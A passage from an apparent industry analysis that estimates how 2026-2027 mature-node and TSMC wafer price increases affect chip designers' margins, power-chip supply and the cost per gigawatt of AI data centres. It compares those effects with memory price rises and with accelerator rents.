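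TSMC's increase helps its rivals in turn. 赵 writes in *报道：台积电已通知客户，成熟制程2027年1月起涨价、预计涨幅为个位数百分比* that the July notices would give UMC, PSMC and Vanguard better grounds for asking for higher prices. The orders TSMC gives up probably help them even more than its higher prices do. Vanguard has never been fully independent of TSMC, which was a large shareholder for decades and recorded a gain of NT$63 billion (about $2 billion) from selling and revaluing Vanguard shares in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC has also licensed technology for a 12-inch fab that Vanguard is building with a partner. The fab had not opened as of May, according to TrendForce.

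Samsung, another seller, has told customers it will close its remaining 8-inch foundry lines by the end of 2030, the Korean trade publication The Elec reported in November 2026. Samsung's three lines could process about 250,000 wafers a month, but one was due to close in late 2026, leaving capacity for fewer than 200,000. If Samsung is using 70% of the remaining capacity, its customers will need other suppliers for up to 140,000 wafers a month. Samsung's foundry chief said the business still made money but competed entirely on price.

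Small Korean companies that design power-management and display chips face most of the disruption from Samsung's exit from the 8-inch foundry business, according to 이 (2026), *삼성 8인치 파운드리 철수에 팹리스 비상…전력·디스플레이 반도체 차질 우려*. Other foundries are running close to full capacity (Wang, 2026, *Samsung to exit 8-inch foundry business by 2030, report says*), and moving to a 12-inch line would require these companies to redesign and retest their chips. Most of the disruption will come after 2027, but companies that look for new suppliers early will add to demand at DB HiTek and in Taiwan.

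Chinese foundries could eventually hold prices down. China accounts for nearly 70% of the world's new 12-inch mature capacity, according to TrendForce, and designers of display drivers and image sensors have been moving production there for steadier prices. However, some Western customers don't want their chips made in China. Chinese foundries are also busy, and Nexchip's customers would probably not have accepted a price increase if they'd had cheaper offers elsewhere. Chinese fabs will probably put pressure on TSMC's 28nm price first, since few of them can make 12nm or 16nm chips.

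Weak consumer demand may limit prices sooner than competition does. In January 2026, TrendForce warned that weak demand might keep 8-inch price increases below what foundries were considering, and the average increase in the first half of the year was somewhat smaller than they had considered. For the first quarter of 2027, 张 cites a forecast of 4% to 8% increases on all 8-inch and 12-inch mature nodes.

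### What the November notices cost chip designers

In November, Taiwanese chip designers received notices of much larger increases, between 10% and over 20%. Designers expect to lose 4 to 5 percentage points of gross margin if they don't pass these on to customers, which implies that they spend between 20% and 50% of their sales on wafers. The table shows the margin loss at three levels of wafer spending in that range, with the B200 for comparison.

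| Wafers as a share of the selling price | Points lost at 3% | Points lost at 10% | Points lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3.7% (Nvidia B200) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A designer that spends 40% of its revenue on wafers would lose 8 percentage points of margin if all its foundries charged 20% more, well above the estimated loss of 4 to 5 points. A loss of that size would mean its wafer prices rose by 10% to 12.5% on average. The 20% figure therefore probably applies to only a few processes, or to companies that spend less of their revenue on wafers. TrendForce's forecast that 8-inch prices will rise the most fits the first explanation.

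According to 黃, this is the designers' second increase in two quarters, because some foundries and chip packaging and testing companies had already raised prices in 2026. 科创板日报's *涨幅最高超20% 芯片代工环节或现调价 ASIC厂商毛利率承压* (2026) notes that packaging and testing companies had not announced a further increase by mid-November, but might still do so.

The new foundry prices start in the first quarter, but designers expect the higher costs to affect the chips they ship around March or April 2027, so they are trying to agree new prices with their own customers before April. A designer with several months of old stock has longer to negotiate, while one that signed a full-year fixed-price contract may have to absorb the increase.

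A $3,000 wafer made on the 28nm node holds about 6,860 chips of 10 square millimetres each. If 95% of them work, the wafer yields 6,500 chips at 46 cents each. If packaging and testing cost another 23 cents and the chip sells for $1.15, the designer's gross margin is 40%. A 10% rise in the wafer price would then add 4.6 cents to the cost of each chip. The designer could recover that by charging 4% more, but would need to charge 6.7% more to keep its margin at 40%.

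The same 10% rise costs Nvidia about $130 per B200 but barely changes its margin. The B200's processor dies, including those lost in packaging, make up about a fifth of its manufacturing cost, which is less than a fifth of its selling price. A cheap chip has no expensive memory, so wafers make up more of its manufacturing cost, and its designer can't charge much more than the chip costs to make. Wafers can therefore account for ten times as large a share of its price as of the B200's, even though its die costs less than half a dollar.

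### Which products designers might drop

According to TechSpot, Taiwanese chip designers say they can't absorb the whole increase and that prices are hardest to raise on cheap chips. Besides moving wafers from cheap products to custom AI chips, some are prepared to leave whole markets or make more customised power-management chips.

When wafers are scarce, a designer has the most reason to give up the chips that earn the least per wafer. Suppose competition has pushed the price of the 28nm chip down to 80 cents. After packaging and testing, a wafer of these chips earns the designer about $710. A 20% increase in the wafer price reduces that to about $110, which has to pay for engineers, sales staff and everything else. If the designer can sell a different chip of the same size for $2, a wafer of those earns about $7,900 even at the higher price.

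Switching isn't always possible, because a 28nm wafer can't replace one from an 8-inch power line, and a customised chip takes time to design. But if several designers stop selling the same cheap chip, the rest can charge more for it. Larger chip companies have already shown that buyers will pay more. STMicroelectronics, Infineon and NXP, which sell many chips to carmakers, raised prices by 10% to 20% during 2026, according to 张. That is much more than a 10% rise in wafer prices would justify on its own.

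### The power chips beside an accelerator

Each AI processor needs dozens of supporting chips, many of them for power. A B200 uses about 1,000 watts, and its transistors run at less than one volt. At 0.8 volts, it draws 1,250 amps. No single power chip can supply that much, so server makers split the load among many small ones placed around the processor. If each handles 50 amps, the processor needs 25 of them, plus a controller to coordinate them.

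These chips cost very little compared with the processor. At an assumed $2 each, 25 of them cost $50. If wafers make up 40% of that and foundries raise wafer prices by 20%, the set costs $4 more. That is about 3% of what a 10% increase in 4nm wafer prices adds to the cost of a B200.

For AI companies, a shortage of power chips is a bigger problem than a higher price, because an accelerator can't run without them. Doubling the price of all 25 power chips would add only $50 to the cost of an accelerator that sells for about $35,000. AI companies can therefore outbid television makers for the same 8-inch capacity, which gives foundries good reason to convert more of their display-driver lines to power chips.

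## The cost of an AI data centre

A 10% rise in TSMC's prices would add about $110 million, or 0.2%, to the cost of a large AI data centre, which is about $47 billion. If Nvidia and the companies that assemble its servers also raised their prices enough to keep their percentage margins, the buyer would pay about 1% more. Higher memory prices add roughly $7 billion to the cost of the same data centre.

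### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures AI data centres by the power they can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre filled with Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks in *AI Value Chain*, a report for the investment bank Bernstein. Each rack holds 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 server processors. They estimated the price of a rack from Nvidia's specifications, memory prices and conversations with people in the industry.

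A rack draws 220 kilowatts. The analysts assume this is 78% of the power the data centre needs for each rack, with cooling and other equipment using the rest. Each rack therefore needs 281 kilowatts in total, so a gigawatt is enough for 3,557 racks, or about 256,000 accelerators.

| Part | Per rack | Per gigawatt | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, without HBM | $3.96 million | $14.1 billion | 30% |
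| HBM | $1.09 million | $3.9 billion | 8% |
| Server processors | $0.18 million | $0.6 billion | 1% |
| Memory for the server processors | $0.80 million | $2.9 billion | 6% |
| Storage | $1.28 million | $4.6 billion | 10% |
| Networking | $1.27 million | $4.5 billion | 10% |
| Cooling, power delivery, chassis and other parts | $0.51 million | $1.8 billion | 4% |
| **All racks** | **$9.09 million** | **$32.3 billion** | **68%** |
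| Electrical and mechanical systems | | $11.2 billion | 24% |
| Land and building | | $3.8 billion | 8% |
| **Total** | | **$47.3 billion** | **100%** |

The total may be a little high. Industry contacts told the analysts that everything outside the racks costs $12 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, and the analysts used $15 billion. They also added the cost of HBM to the reported $55,000 price of a Rubin, although Nvidia sells the processor and its memory as one package. If the $55,000 already includes the memory, a rack costs $8 million and the data centre about $43 billion. That rack price is close to Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million, reported by Tom's Hardware, though Bernstein's analysts think such lower figures rely on old memory prices.

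Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles many of these racks, gave the same total as Bernstein, Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Liu was probably quoting Bernstein, since his figures for the number of racks (3,557), the price of each rack ($9.1 million) and the annual power bill ($1.3 billion) were also the same.

### What TSMC's increase adds

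TSMC earns about $1.1 billion from each gigawatt of Blackwell Ultra or Rubin systems, according to a UBS estimate in iTiger's *TSMC Reaps Huge Gains from AI Infrastructure Boom*. An article on Bernstein's earlier study of Blackwell data centres, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, gives a similar $1 billion to $1.2 billion for foundries. A 10% increase on $1.1 billion is $110 million:

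**$110 million ÷ $47.3 billion = 0.23%**

A 25% price increase would add $275 million, or 0.58%, to the cost of the data centre, but only if every chip in it came from wafers above the agreed volume.

Both results are probably too high for wafers alone, because TSMC's revenue includes CoWoS packaging. A 10% wafer price increase adds about $156 to the cost of each Rubin, or $40 million for 256,000 of them, which is less than 0.1% of the data centre's cost. The $110 million also allows for packaging, server processors and networking chips.

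### From the rack to the AI service

So far, the calculation assumes that each seller passes on exactly its extra cost. If each seller instead keeps its percentage margin, the increase grows at every step:

**final increase = TSMC's increase ÷ [(1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × …]**

Here *m₁*, *m₂* and so on are the gross margins of the companies between TSMC and the final buyer. Nvidia's is about 75%. Foxconn and Quanta, two large server makers, had gross margins of 6% to 7% in 2025, according to Rasgon and colleagues.

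Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site puts the yearly cost of servers at 24% of their purchase price and that of buildings at 13%. These rates spread the purchase price over each asset's working life and include a return for investors. At these rates, and with Bernstein's prices and power bill, a Vera Rubin data centre costs about $11 billion a year, or $4.90 per accelerator per hour if customers rent every accelerator all the time.

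The table assumes that all of TSMC's chips reach the data centre through Nvidia, that the cloud company has a 40% gross margin, and that the AI company spends half its revenue on rented computing.

| Buyer's extra cost | 10% rise, extra cost only | 10% rise, margins kept | 25% rise, extra cost only | 25% rise, margins kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, per gigawatt | $110 million | $110 million | $275 million | $275 million |
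| Server maker, per gigawatt | $110 million | $440 million | $275 million | $1.1 billion |
| Data centre owner, per gigawatt | $110 million | $473 million | $275 million | $1.18 billion |
| Data centre owner, share of total | 0.23% | 1.0% | 0.58% | 2.5% |
| AI company, per accelerator-hour | 1.2 cents | 8.4 cents | 2.9 cents | 21 cents |
| AI user, on a $100 bill | 7 cents | $1.03 | 18 cents | $2.58 |

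Most of the difference between the two cases comes from Nvidia. To keep its margin, Nvidia has to raise its price by $4 for every extra $1 of cost, while the server makers add only 7% or 8% to what they pay. In the second case, the data centre's owner pays $473 million, of which TSMC receives $110 million, Nvidia $330 million and the server makers $33 million.

The second case is an upper bound, because Nvidia is unlikely to mark up a cost increase that much. Bernstein's analysts expected the price of HBM to rise to $48 per gigabyte in 2027 and Nvidia to charge its customers about $53, a mark-up of only 10%. If Nvidia marked up the increase in wafer costs by the same 10%, the owner would pay about $130 million more, or 0.3% of the total.

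### How much memory has added

Server memory prices have risen far more than wafer prices. In July, TechSpot wrote that memory makers had quintupled their prices since the previous year. That is roughly right for ordinary server memory (DRAM) and storage, but not for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) found that contract prices for server DRAM rose by 64% in the second half of 2025, and forecast a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would make server DRAM six times as expensive as in mid-2025. The report's figures for server storage drives are 35% and 235%, which would make them 4.5 times as expensive.

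HBM prices rose later than ordinary DRAM prices because memory makers set them once a year. *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (TrendForce, 2026) explains that HBM contracts therefore did not keep up with the quarterly increases in ordinary DRAM. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) reports that TrendForce put the average HBM price at $1.74 per gigabit in 2026 and $3.84 in 2027. That is an increase from about $14 to $31 per gigabyte.

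Nvidia may pay slightly more than the average, because Rubin uses the newer HBM4. The investment bank Cantor heard at a trade show in August that SK Hynix would charge Nvidia $32 per gigabyte, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40 (박, 2026, *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). SK Hynix said in October that it had agreed 2027 prices with its main customers (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*), but it did not publish them. If Nvidia pays $32 and adds 10%, Bernstein's $53 is too high and a gigawatt costs about $1.3 billion less, a difference 12 times the effect of a 10% TSMC increase.

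We can estimate how much all the memory price increases add to the cost of a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks. Storage chips have quadrupled in price since Bernstein's previous estimate, in 2025. The table assumes the same rise for the low-power memory attached to the server processors.

| Price change | Added per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| HBM from about $17 to $35 per gigabyte | $1.4 billion |
| Memory for server processors up fourfold | $2.1 billion |
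| Storage up fourfold | $3.4 billion |
| **All memory and storage** | **$6.9 billion** |
| TSMC's prices up 10%, extra cost only | $0.11 billion |
| TSMC's prices up 10%, margins kept | $0.47 billion |

Memory therefore adds about 60 times as much as TSMC's increase in the first case and 15 times as much in the second.

TrendForce expects memory (DRAM and storage chips) to take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, much more than the 24% of an AI data centre's cost that Bernstein estimates. Cloud companies also buy ordinary servers, in which memory is a larger part of the cost, but 68% still looks too high. TrendForce expects total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. If memory takes 68% of the total, spending on everything else has to fall by 9%, in a year when Nvidia expects its sales to grow strongly.

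Memory prices should rise more slowly in 2027. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for ordinary DRAM, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), compound to an increase of between 8% and 31% over the year. Long-term contracts also cap some increases. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that nearly half of purchases in the fourth quarter of 2026 came under such caps. The low end of the DRAM forecast is within Nikkei's range for TSMC's price increases, but DRAM prices have already multiplied.

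### Why rents may not follow costs

Cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour, and in a shortage the rent depends on what customers will pay, not on what the equipment cost. TSMC's increase doesn't change the cost of accelerators already in use. It could raise rents only later, if it led companies to build fewer data centres.

Blackwell rents appear to be well above cost. In late November 2026, the implied rental price was $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Customers may have paid something different, because these prices are implied. Applying the same method as before to Bernstein's figures for a Blackwell data centre gives a cost of about $2.50 an hour, or $3.60 if the accelerators stand idle 30% of the time.

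Hourly rents also change too quickly for TSMC's increase to be visible in them. The B200's rent rose by about 43 cents an hour in one week, while the B300's fell by 66 cents. Even if every seller kept its margin, a 10% TSMC increase would add 8.4 cents to the hourly rent of the newer Rubin.

The shortage also keeps older accelerators valuable. Nvidia's H100, from the generation before Blackwell, still rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October on an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Bernstein's analysts think owners should run old accelerators for as long as possible while computing is scarce, even though new ones do more work per dollar.

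The length of a contract can matter more than the cost of the chips. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed in November that computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one.

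Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on short-term computing, but it also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and stock-based pay, is a better measure of the effect of short-term computing. It fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term contracts. If rents on the $5 billion had been 1% higher, as in the case where every seller keeps its margin, Anthropic would have paid $50 million more and its adjusted margin would have fallen another 0.3 points.

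Prices for AI services don't reliably follow costs either. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while its computing costs were rising. That is about 3.5% of its revenue, more than three times the extra 1% that a user might pay if every company in the chain kept its margin.

### Effects on building plans

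Anthropic has given the price of renting computing as a reason to build more data centres. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and says its own dedicated data centres will let it replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. But higher chip prices would make those data centres slightly more expensive too.

TSMC's increase would hardly change the size of the data centre a company could build on a fixed budget. A budget that now covers 1,000 megawatts would cover about 998 megawatts after a 10% rise if sellers passed on only the extra cost, or 990 if they kept their percentage margins. After a 25% rise, it would cover 976 if sellers kept those margins. The increases in memory prices reduce the figure to about 850.

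Memory costs are large enough to affect what cloud companies buy. In August, TrendForce relayed a report that Nvidia planned to raise its prices to pass higher memory costs on to customers such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle. TrendForce expects cloud companies either to spend more on the accelerators they planned to buy or to put less memory in each system. Shortages can also force companies to use less memory. People at the August trade show told Cantor that Nvidia wanted smaller HBM stacks in its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, because there was not enough memory to ship about 15 million accelerators with larger ones.

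Financing costs could also matter more than TSMC's prices. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. If a company borrows the full $47.3 billion for a gigawatt of capacity, each additional percentage point of interest costs it $473 million a year. A 10% increase in TSMC's prices would cost it the same amount only once, and only if every seller keeps its margin.

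### Performance per dollar

New accelerators cost more per gigawatt but perform many more calculations. The next table uses Rasgon and colleagues' comparison of three generations. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, here with low-precision (8-bit) numbers.

| System | Cost per gigawatt | Exaflops per gigawatt | Exaflops per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $37.0 billion | 3,117 | 84 |
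| GB200 (Blackwell) | $40.5 billion | 4,269 | 105 |
| Vera Rubin | $47.3 billion | 8,964 | 189 |

Performance per dollar rose by 25% from the H100 to Blackwell and by 79% from Blackwell to Vera Rubin. A 10% increase in TSMC's prices would reduce the 79% gain to between 78% and 79%. The 25% price increase would still leave a gain of 75%, even if every company in the supply chain kept its profit margin.

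If the two generations are two years apart, performance per dollar improves by about 2.5% a month. The 10% increase would then cancel out about three days of improvement if sellers passed on only the extra cost, or 12 days if they kept their percentage margins. The 25% increase would cancel out about a month of improvement in the worst case.

These gains are based on Nvidia's specifications, which give a chip's top speed when it can skip zeros in the data. Real AI models run more slowly, and their speed often depends on how fast the memory delivers data. The 79% may therefore be too high or too low for a particular model, but TSMC's price increase would cancel the gain only if the gain were very small.

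Customers who rent accelerators may receive little of the gain. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) describe Rubin as a "step jump" in performance for its total cost, and ask whether the benefit will go to users, cloud companies, AI developers, memory makers or Nvidia. While computing is scarce, a cloud company can charge more for a faster accelerator and keep part of the benefit.
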